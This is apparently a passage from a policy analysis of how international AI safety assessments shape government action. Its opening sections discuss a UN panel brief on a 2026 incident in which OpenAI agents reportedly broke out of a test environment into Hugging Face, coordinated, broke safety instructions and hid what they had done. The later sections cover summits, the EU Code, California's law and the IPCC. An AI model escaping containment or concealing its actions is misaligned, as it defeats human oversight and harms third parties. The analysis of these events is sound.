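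In the press release, Bengio lists three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: it pursues a goal they did not intend, it is capable enough to succeed, and its environment does not stop it. He says all three came together in the summer of 2026 "in a real system, not a laboratory". The conditions have different possible remedies, since better training could remove the goal and better security could change the environment.

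The Panel speaks most firmly about the events themselves and the failures in OpenAI's safeguards. It found simultaneous failures in how OpenAI isolated the network, handled credentials, monitored the agents and responded to them. It calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. It is more concerned about current training methods, but claims only that they can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

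The Panel is much more cautious about the future. It does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it also refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Its main conclusion is that stopping this incident does not show that anyone could stop more capable agents. This is correct but weak, because no single success could show that, and it leaves governments to decide how likely failure is.

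The United Nations press release is bolder, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a phrase that Common Dreams and Digital Trends repeated. Digital Trends also wrote that the Panel wants layered defences, activity logs and ways to shut agents down, but the Panel had presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. Some readers were therefore told of these practices as recommendations, despite the Panel's rule against making any. The same article reported that Guterres had backed the findings and called for a new international body to set standards for AI, a step that the Panel's members had avoided recommending in July.

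### Who disagreed

OpenAI largely shares the Panel's interpretation. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In August, OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

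This agreement gives the Panel some support, since OpenAI knows more about its agents than anyone else. But the company also has an interest in blaming a misaligned model, which sounds like a hard scientific problem facing the whole industry, rather than a badly secured test, which sounds like negligence.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents in the brief did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and fails to enforce limits. They say the Panel presented a familiar failure of secure design and corporate conduct as a technical mystery, and so shifted the blame from the company to the model. They also criticise the Panel as opaque.

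They are right that the question of responsibility needs more than a technical answer, but their account of the cause is compatible with the Panel's. The Panel uses "misalignment" to include cases where training leads a system to behave in ways its developers did not intend. It also writes that such behaviour follows from companies' deliberate choices about training, evaluation and deployment. The agents tried to get out because of their training and succeeded because security was poor. If a government dealt only with security, agents would still try to get out, and every future test environment would have to contain them.

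Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it also compares the agents' written reasoning with motivated reasoning in people, and writes that some agents "willingly" risked their own reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the agents' text only shows what output was plausible given the training data and the context.

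This criticism weakens some of the Panel's claims more than others. Records of network traffic and altered files can show that agents left their environment, coordinated and hid what they had done, whatever their written reasoning means. The claim that agents *knowingly* broke safety instructions depends much more on treating that reasoning as evidence of what they recognised. The Panel would have a stronger case if it marked which findings come from recorded actions and which from the agents' own words.

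The remaining dispute is about remedies. The Panel calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs, but says that applying it to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay. Tucker and colleagues think that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already enough reason to act, without contested claims about catastrophe. Their argument seems right for the harm at Hugging Face, but it is less convincing for the largest harms, because a company that could not pay for a disaster has too little financial incentive to prevent it.

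Saxe told Scientific American he thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. He still expected people to look back on it as an "inflection point" in AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, used the incident to support its view that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The Panel declined to give a date, which makes it more cautious than some of those who welcomed its warning.

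### What a fast brief gains and loses

The Panel published its brief less than ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly and two days before the Security Council discussed AI. The next annual report is due at the Dialogue in May 2027, ten months after the disclosure. If the Panel had saved its analysis for that report, governments might already have decided how to respond by the time they received it.

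Ten weeks also seems to have been long enough for the Panel to avoid relying on the two companies' first impressions, as a brief published in July would have had to. OpenAI changed its explanation during that time, and METR's review appeared only in August. Waiting for an outside investigation delayed the Panel by a few weeks but made its account much more credible.

The main drawback of focusing on one incident is that it can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Bengio pointed out that this was not the only observation of misaligned goals, and OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour at about the time the brief appeared. But these are still cases that companies found and chose to publish, so a rise in such reports could mean that agents are misbehaving more or that companies are looking harder. The Panel notes that no single organisation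 or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This is a good argument for shared incident reporting, which would also provide incident counts for a later annual report.

Publishing a brief also draws attention to its subject. In the preliminary report, the Panel cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. That harm has so far affected far more people than agents escaping from tests, but it received only a short passage. The Panel may have been right to write about agents first, since the evidence was new and the possible consequences severe. An annual report makes such choices easier to judge because the subjects appear side by side. The Panel could get some of this benefit by explaining why it chose the subject of each brief and which others it considered but put off.

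The brief appeared as an "advance unedited version", and the Panel promised to post updates at the same address with a list of earlier versions. This suits an event that investigators are still studying, as long as officials who quote the brief say which version they used. The Panel can also correct its language without waiting for the next annual report, and readers can check whether it has changed the passages that Tucker and colleagues objected to.

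## What governments did after the AI assessments

Governments have held three AI summits since the first version of the International AI Safety Report came out, and each time they issued a statement within weeks of a new edition. In 2025 the European Union also published a code of practice for developers of the most capable models, and California passed a law covering such developers. The four-step test of influence (citation, adoption of terms, credit and difference) is easiest to apply to official texts like these, because anyone can check whether they cite the report and what they use it for.

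### The summit statements

The most favorable summit references to the report date from Seoul in May 2024, the month the interim version appeared. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the texts. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration with an annex on the science of AI safety, in which they affirmed their intention to use assessments such as the Safety Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, in which they only noted that the interim version was out and looked forward to the final one.

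The ministers were more specific than the leaders about the dangers. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

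The concern behind this plan probably didn't come from the interim version's findings, because Bengio's team had found no strong evidence at the time that AI systems helped people develop biological weapons. The ministers were responding to a possibility that the scientists had not confirmed, which is a defensible way to handle the evidence dilemma. Britain had commissioned the report and co-chaired the summit, so a friendly mention of the report was to be expected.

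The first full edition came out in January 2025, as the ministers had asked, and the Paris summit followed on 10 and 11 February. The summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) does not mention the report or the thresholds. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the planned UN Panel and Global Dialogue, praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and promised to keep addressing the risks AI poses to information integrity. Most of the text is about access to AI, energy use, jobs and sustainable development.

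Of the 27 countries whose ministers signed in Seoul, 21 also signed in Paris, as did the EU, so a change in signatories does not explain why the statement changed. Most of the governments that had planned to define thresholds for severe risk signed a text nine months later that omitted the subject.

The most important countries that did not sign the declaration were the United States and Britain. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry and that governments should put pro-growth policies ahead of safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the United States reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but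 that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security.

The British objection is consistent with taking the Safety Report seriously, since cyberattacks and weapons are among the report's main subjects. But the spokesperson quoted by the BBC did not cite the report, and an analyst at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the statement. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. The British government had paid for the report but did not get it into the statement, and it did not sign the statement.

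A year later, the New Delhi summit produced an even less cautious text. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers, including the United States, Britain and China. (The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.) The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". In the closest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that enable innovation. They also welcome a voluntary collection of testing tools and benchmarks.

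| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest edition of the Safety Report | Interim version | First full edition | Second full edition |
| Signatories | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency |
| Mention of the report | Leaders intend to use it to guide policy, ministers note it | None | None |
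| Severe risks | Ministers plan to define thresholds | Nothing on thresholds | Neither "risk" nor "safety" appears |
| Notable absences | China | Britain and the United States | None among the leading AI powers |

The texts suggest that the focus widened from frontier risks to development mainly in Paris, and that India took the change further a year later. The Week, however, describes India as the host that widened the focus.

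Over these 21 months the evidence of risk became stronger, notably on biological weapons. If the reports had been driving the summit statements, governments should have written more about severe risks, but they wrote less. The host's priorities and the new American administration are more likely causes of this change. The number of signatories may also have mattered, because getting nearly 90 governments to endorse a text means leaving out whatever any important one of them dislikes. There is slight evidence for this from Seoul, where a group of 11 signatories promised to use the report and a group of 28, a day later, only noted it. However, it was the larger group that made the plan on thresholds, so more signatories do not always produce a weaker text.

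Taking part in the report made no visible difference either. Of the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, 27 are on the embassy's list of endorsers (all but Nigeria and Türkiye), as are 60 countries that nominated nobody. Governments that had spent a year commenting on drafts about emerging risks were as willing as others to sign a declaration that does not mention those risks.

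Timing may explain part of this. The Safety Report's writers aim to publish just before a summit, but by then officials have nearly finished the summit statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states had all voted to endorse the Paris text by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The 2026 edition of the report came out on 3 February. One week later, the Council circulated a revised draft of the New Delhi text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which differs from the adopted declaration in little more than spelling and grammar. An edition published two weeks before a summit can inform the speeches, but it is unlikely to change the text. To influence the text, the writers would have to publish before negotiations start, or the nominees would have to brief their own negotiators from the drafts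 they have already read.

### How officials describe their use of the report

On 20 February 2026, the day after governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a panel at the summit discussed the second edition. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) provides a rough transcript. The only minister on the panel was Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development. The others were Bengio; Adam Beaumont, director of AISI, which runs the report's secretariat; and two senior advisers to the report, Alondra Nelson and Lee Tiedrich, who moderated. Because these four have ties to the report, their praise is weak evidence of its influence, and Teo's remarks are the most informative.

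Teo compared AI with aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but it could not run a busy airport without caring how others build and maintain aircraft. A country that wants its people to adopt AI has the same interest in the safety of systems that foreign companies make. She said policymakers have to turn what they learn about safety into "operable guardrails", which usually means standards, regulations or laws. If they choose the wrong requirements, they may slow innovation and give citizens a false promise of protection.

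The law Teo gave as an example requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. Singapore passed it in 2025, so it cannot have resulted from the 2026 edition. An earlier edition might have contributed, but Teo did not say so. She attributed the law to people's misuse of AI to make such images, which often target women and children. She also said that almost every policymaker she meets is upset at having to answer constituents' concerns about them.

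She advised the panel that work on AI safety in Southeast Asia should start with dangers everyone already faces, because ministers will stop paying attention if the discussion feels too theoretical. She named harmful images and cybersecurity. The 2026 edition covers both, but it does not offer the tests and practical tools she wanted, even imperfect ones. She gave the example of people who buy a sofa from IKEA and rely on the company's claim that it has survived thousands of jumps, rather than testing it themselves. Users of AI need the same assurance, which takes standards, mandatory requirements or perhaps insurance schemes that reward careful developers.

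Nelson, a former White House science official, did not think lack of knowledge was the main obstacle. She valued the report as a "ground truth" in a field where policymakers get much of their information from journalism. But she said everyone knows what needs to be done, and hoped the report would help produce "stronger political spines". If she is right, better evidence will do little to persuade reluctant ministers to act, though it will help willing ones defend their decisions.

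Bengio said he still supported the ban on recommendations, but thought that scientists, economists and social scientists could set out several reasonable policies, including doing nothing, and describe the expected consequences of each. This would give officials something closer to what Teo asked for, though choosing which options to list is a judgement that governments could dispute. The UN Panel moved some way towards Bengio's approach in September, when its brief presented safety practices from other industries as options.

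The Australian government has made more modest public use of the report. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026, summarises the second edition and names the Australian nominee. It also says, in general terms, that uncertainty about AI's progress "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risks. It announces no decision. The page satisfies the first step of the test and shows that a nominee's country is spreading the findings, as the panel's members agree to do.

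### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed rules on severe risk. Its safety and security chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Companies may use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the chapter agree to identify the serious risks of their most capable models, estimate how likely and harmful each risk is, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

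The chapter does not name the International AI Safety Report in its recitals or ten commitments, although Bengio chaired one of the three working groups listed on the chapter's cover. In a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the European Commission had appointed them nine months earlier to lead the drafting. Bengio was therefore helping to write the Code while his team was finishing the first full edition of the report. He must have used the same knowledge for both, and the report's ideas more plausibly reached the Code through him than through a minister reading its summary. The report's separate effect is almost impossible to measure, because Bengio would have brought his expertise to the Code even if he had never chaired an assessment.

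The drafters cited a report on securing model weights from RAND, an American research organisation, so the missing citation does not seem to reflect a general avoidance of outside work. A company that signs the Code has to explain how far its security measures follow recognised standards or guidance, and the drafters gave RAND's report as an example. A company can compare its defences with guidance of that kind, but the Safety Report is not allowed to make recommendations, so it contains no requirement for a regulator to point to.

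The Code could still give assessments a formal role. When companies list the risks a model might pose, they must consider relevant information from the Commission's AI Office, the EU's scientific panel, and "other initiatives" that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose. The drafters gave the network of AI safety institutes as an example. The wording seems to allow the AI Office to endorse the Safety Report or the UN Panel's briefs as well. Signatories would then have to consider each new edition when identifying risks, which is more than any summit has asked of them.

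In one respect, the Code continues work that the Seoul ministers had planned. For each risk, it normally requires companies to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers resemble the thresholds that the Paris statement left out, except that each company sets its own. The obligation to assess severe risks comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, before the report's first full edition. The report therefore cannot have caused the obligation, though it may have influenced the details of the Code.

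The Code also gives regulators information that reviewers of published work often lack. By the time they release a model, companies that sign must send the AI Office a report that includes the results of all relevant tests and random samples of the model's answers. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report on the breach within five days of learning that the model was involved. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore get more information about the newest models than either international assessment contains, and get it sooner.

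### California's own expert report

California is the clearest case of an expert report that led to a law, but the report was not international. After vetoing a bill on the most powerful AI systems in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for a policy framework. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published their findings as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. In its September analysis of a new bill, SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". This case passes the third step of the test because a legislative committee credited the report.

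The bill's content supports the committee's statement. Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* lists transparency first among the experts' priorities, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as a light-touch bill that relies on transparency and is much narrower than the one Newsom vetoed. The report probably influenced what kind of law California passed. It is less clear whether the state would have passed a law without it. Supporters of the first bill would have tried again anyway, and after the veto they had good reason to propose something narrower.

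The Safety Report may have influenced California indirectly. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. According to Industry Insider, the California experts used the same three categories, and the National Law Review noted that they acknowledged an "evidence dilemma", a phrase the Safety Report also uses. This is good evidence for the second step, because two groups are unlikely to have chosen the same phrase and categories independently.

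The terms could have spread through people as easily as through the document. Many contributors to the California report work at Stanford, which also supplied writers for the Safety Report. One of them, Anka Reuel, was also a vice-chair for the EU's Code. Much of the expert work on AI policy in 2025 came from a small community whose members advised several governments at once. These experts could have brought the same ideas to Brussels and Sacramento even if no official there had read the Safety Report.

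Unlike the Safety Report, the California report could make recommendations. A governor who had rejected one bill and needed an acceptable alternative had asked for them, and legislators could write them into a bill in the same session the report came out. Neither international assessment has a client with such a definite use for it.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN Panel has an official audience, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and said that the Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action". According to the UN's published text of his remarks, he also said that governments could no longer claim they did not know, and promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI.

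The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, the Panel presented its findings and Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities. Participants stressed science-based cooperation as the basis for addressing trust, equity and access. Transparency and capacity match two gaps the Panel had reported. Guterres may have taken them from the report, but the problems were familiar enough that he could have named them without it. Red lines, or limits that no one may cross, are a political proposal that the Panel is not allowed to make.

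The General Assembly had provided for the meeting in the resolution that created the Panel, so the report's findings did not prompt it. Governments had less than a week to study the report before they met, and no delegation had to say which findings it accepted. On the four-step test, the report got as far as a formal presentation, slightly more than a citation.

State representatives also tended to emphasise different things from the scientists. Before the meeting, Kawamori interviewed the co-chairs of the Dialogue and the Panel for the UN News article *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*. Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired the Dialogue, mentioned propaganda and coercion but also said AI could be a great equaliser. He pointed out that frontier developers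 are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries fear being left behind for good. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, spoke about AI's use in public services and about countries that still struggle with basic connectivity.

The Panel's report covers both sets of concerns, and the ambassadors' interest in unequal access suggests that its breadth was useful. That breadth also means a government can respond sincerely by asking for computing power and training, while leaving the findings on dangerous capabilities to the two countries where the developers are. Ressa told Kawamori that no country could deal with AI alone and that the UN was the body that could provide a multilateral solution, but that the question now was whether its member states would act.

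### Talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. This was the year's most important intergovernmental step on AI, and it took place outside the UN. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024. She finds the gap remarkable, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents with frontier systems.

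This decision came at least six weeks before the Panel's first report and before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so neither can have caused it. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a preview of the May summit, links the return of AI safety to the agenda with Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose results on cyberattack tasks had far exceeded AISI's earlier trends. That is one newsletter's interpretation, but it fits the Americans' stated purpose. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to produce best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors.

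Misuse by such groups is also one of the Safety Report's main subjects, and the second edition had been out for three months. However, Bessent's aim does not depend on anything specific to the report, because any government that learned a commercial model could break into networks would want to keep it from criminals and terrorists. Both countries can support this aim without limiting their own AI development, which may be why Bessent chose to mention it rather than another.

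Chinese statements show some interest in safety and considerable suspicion of American motives. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that shortly before the May summit the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and a challenge that China shares with the United States. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Kimmel, cites a later opinion article in Chinese state media that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel wrote shortly before the next summit that there were still few details about the dialogue and that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances.

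China's record at the AI summits is also mixed. It nominated an adviser to the Safety Report but is not on either list of signatories from Seoul, where governments mentioned the report. It joined the Paris and New Delhi statements, which do not mention it. China's choices seem to have depended more on who convened the meeting and what else was in the text than on its view of the science.

On 25 September, after the summit, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a further dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Panel had published its brief on AI agents only four days earlier, which left very little time for it to change an agreement between two heads of state, and the two governments had been preparing the dialogue since May.

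### Incidents, disclosures and competition

If the assessments did not drive the decisions of 2026, the most likely causes are incidents, companies' disclosures about new models, and competition between states. The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Assessments and events | What governments did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Interim version of the Safety Report | Seoul texts mention the report and plan thresholds |
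| January 2025 | First full edition | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | | Paris statement omits the report and the thresholds |
| June–September 2025 | California's expert report (June) | EU publishes its Code (July), California legislators consider SB 53 |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | |
| 18–19 February 2026 | | New Delhi declaration omits the report |
| May 2026 | AISI reports that Mythos Preview has exceeded earlier trends | The United States and China agree to hold talks on AI |
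| 1 July 2026 | Panel's preliminary report | |
| 6–7 July 2026 | | Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | |
| 21 September 2026 | Panel's brief on AI agents | |
| 25 September 2026 | | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents |

Each explanation predicts different government behavior. If assessments drive policy, governments should act after publication and use a finding or term that would be hard to get elsewhere. If incidents drive it, governments should act soon after an incident and address that kind of incident. If competition drives it, they should avoid limits that might help a rival and cooperate mainly on dangers that threaten both sides equally.

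The American decisions fit the last two predictions better than the first. Vance's speech in Paris, a few weeks after the first full edition had set out the risks, was openly about not losing an opportunity. The May talks began with the danger from non-state actors, which both powers face. A channel for incidents is the sort of measure one would expect after a summer in which AI agents broke into a company's systems.

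But the effects of the break-in are hard to separate from those of the Panel's September brief, because the brief was a response to the break-in. A government that acted in late September might have been reacting to the incident, to the Panel's account of it, or to press coverage of both. When one event leads to both a report and a decision, the two will appear close together even if neither affected the other.

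An assessment can also influence governments by shaping how they interpret an incident. An official who hears that AI agents have attacked a company may conclude that the company needs better passwords, that it should pay damages, or that developers are training agents in a dangerous way. The Panel argued for the third conclusion without denying the other two. If governments accept that argument, the brief will have influenced their response, even though the break-in prompted it. The 1985 climate assessment at Villach likewise owed its influence partly to political circumstances.

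The sequence leaves out anything that happened in private. A nominee may have used a draft of the Safety Report to persuade a minister to fund a testing team, and neither would have had a reason to publicize it. Summit statements are a particularly poor place to look for such effects, because their drafters are trying to satisfy dozens of governments and commit them to very little. The reports may have changed some national budgets without changing the Paris or New Delhi texts.

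Interviews with the people who wrote these texts would provide better evidence. An interviewer could ask the negotiators of the New Delhi declaration whether anyone proposed a reference to the Safety Report and who opposed it, then check the answers against the earliest drafts. The interviewer could also ask those who drafted the EU's Code which measures they changed after the report's first full edition appeared. Questions about particular clauses would work best, because people tend to say yes when asked in general whether a report was useful.

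Researchers could also trace distinctive wording through later documents. For example, the Safety Report and the Panel's brief define loss of control differently. If officials writing rules on AI agents in 2027 use the Panel's broader definition, they probably took it from the brief, whether or not they cite it.

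## The climate panel: government approval and slow cycles

Most proposals for an international assessment of AI start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), either to copy it or to avoid its faults. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988. Its authors judge what published studies have established about climate change, and the IPCC does no research of its own. It completed full assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so governments have usually waited five to seven years for a new one, but waited nine for the latest.

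### How the authors write and revise a report

Three working groups each write a volume. One covers the physical science of climate change, another covers its effects and how people can adapt, and the third covers ways to limit emissions. A shorter synthesis report combines them. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of experts chooses among them. The sixth assessment had 782 authors and drew on 66,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

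IPCC reports go through three rounds of comments, according to an IPCC fact sheet (IPCC, 2024). Experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and on a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most readers see. Finally, governments send written comments on the final version of the summary. The sixth assessment received 206,478 comments, and the authors had to reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the finished report, so an outsider can check how the authors dealt with an objection, which readers of the International AI Safety Report cannot do.

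This process is slow. The physical science volume of the sixth assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021. It came out that August, and the synthesis report followed in March 2023, about 26 months after the cutoff. Another year of climate data rarely overturns a main finding. But if AI agents' time horizons double every four months, a figure that old would understate them by a factor of more than 80.

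### What "likely" means

IPCC authors give certain everyday words a fixed meaning. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
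| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges overlap, so calling an outcome "likely" means only that its probability is at least about 66%. Someone planning a sea wall around a "likely" range for sea-level rise may therefore face as much as a one-in-three chance that the true figure falls outside it.

Authors often lack the evidence to give a probability. They can then state their confidence in a finding on a five-point scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. If the evidence doesn't support even that, they describe evidence and agreement separately, for instance as "limited evidence, high agreement". Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they do not know, and asked them to include in each chapter a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence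 to their judgement.

### Approval line by line

Governments accept the long chapters of a report as a whole and approve only the summary line by line, according to a second fact sheet from the IPCC (2024). The scientists who drafted the summary attend the approval meeting to keep every change consistent with the chapters.

The main benefit of government approval is that it makes the result harder for governments to disown. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes them active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the summary. Bommasani (2025) adds in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that negotiators in the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen a summary once governments have endorsed it. This commitment is political and no court enforces it, but neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel on AI has even this much commitment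 from governments.

The main drawback of government approval is that governments can remove material. The best-documented case comes from Berlin in April 2014, where delegates met to approve the summary of the volume on limiting emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) reports that the authors had drafted figures sorting countries into four income groups and comparing their emissions. They argued that income did more to determine a country's emissions than any other indicator they had assessed. Several developing countries objected that the grouping ignored history and that negotiators would use it in the talks on a new climate agreement.

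A smaller group argued about this over three days. The authors offered to remove the word "income" from that section except in a footnote, but some countries still refused. The delegates then deleted four figures, three based on income groups and one on regions. They could not agree on replacement text, so they cut two paragraphs and part of a third. Some governments wanted at least to keep references to the chapters where readers could find the deleted material. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this, and the delegates deleted two of those references as well.

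The data stayed in the full report, which governments do not edit. But a minister who read only the summary would not have learned how emissions differed between richer and poorer countries, a trend the authors considered important for policymakers. Bommasani notes that the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. However, this does not let them keep a true statement in the summary if governments will not agree to it.

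Delegates don't always get their way. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the summary's references to cumulative emissions, the basis for the idea of a limited "carbon budget". According to *Changing climate change*, these references were reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval. The chapter's authors had heard about the opposition and prepared their chapter with it in mind. Government review also tends to lengthen summaries, which grew by 17% to 53% in recent assessments.

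Approval sessions put small delegations at a disadvantage. The session for the latest synthesis report ended 49 hours late, and IISD reported concerns about a "lack of inclusivity". A country that cannot afford to keep its delegates there two more days has no say in the final compromises.

Abolishing the session would not remove politics from the process. *Politics of Approval* traces government influence back to when the bureau is elected, the outline is approved and authors are nominated. The session is at least visible, because the Bulletin's reporters can record who objected to what.

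### Does consensus understate risk?

In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, and three colleagues criticised that year's assessment for its treatment of ice sheets. The 2001 assessment had projected a sea-level rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. The new range was 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Researchers had recently observed such acceleration but could not agree on how to project it. A reader who compared the two ranges without knowing about the omission could easily conclude that the worst case had become less bad.

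The 2007 summary disclosed this omission. It also explained that if the flow increased in line with temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, and that even larger values were possible. But most planners would use the main range. Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued that a group seeking consensus settles on what it can agree to quantify, and so plays down extreme and poorly understood outcomes. They thought governments by then needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than further consensus.

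Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, made a broader case in 2013. They reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with later outcomes and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes and overestimated less often. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to a professional culture in which scientists value restraint and hold dramatic claims to a higher standard than reassuring ones. If they are right, keeping governments out of the drafting will not prevent underestimation, and the independent writers of an AI assessment may have the same bias.

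The climate panel's first assessment projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than in that scenario. The 2007 assessment also made a well-known error that overstated the danger. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts that the assessment predicted the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years.

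Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* cites a study by Galiani and colleagues, who used three language models to score IPCC texts and found that the policymakers' summaries were more extreme than the technical summaries behind them. Pielke is a long-standing critic of how the IPCC presents some of its findings, and a language model's score for tone is a rough measure. Even if the result holds up, it is compatible with Brysse's, which came from comparing projections with later events. A policymakers' summary could exaggerate a technical summary that itself underestimates the danger.

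The evidence that consensus leads to caution is therefore strongest for ice sheets and much weaker as a general rule. The IPCC has also shown that the problem can be reduced. In 2010, Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion. They also encouraged authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects. In the 2021 volume, the authors did this for sea level, writing that they could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

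### The 1990 report and the climate convention

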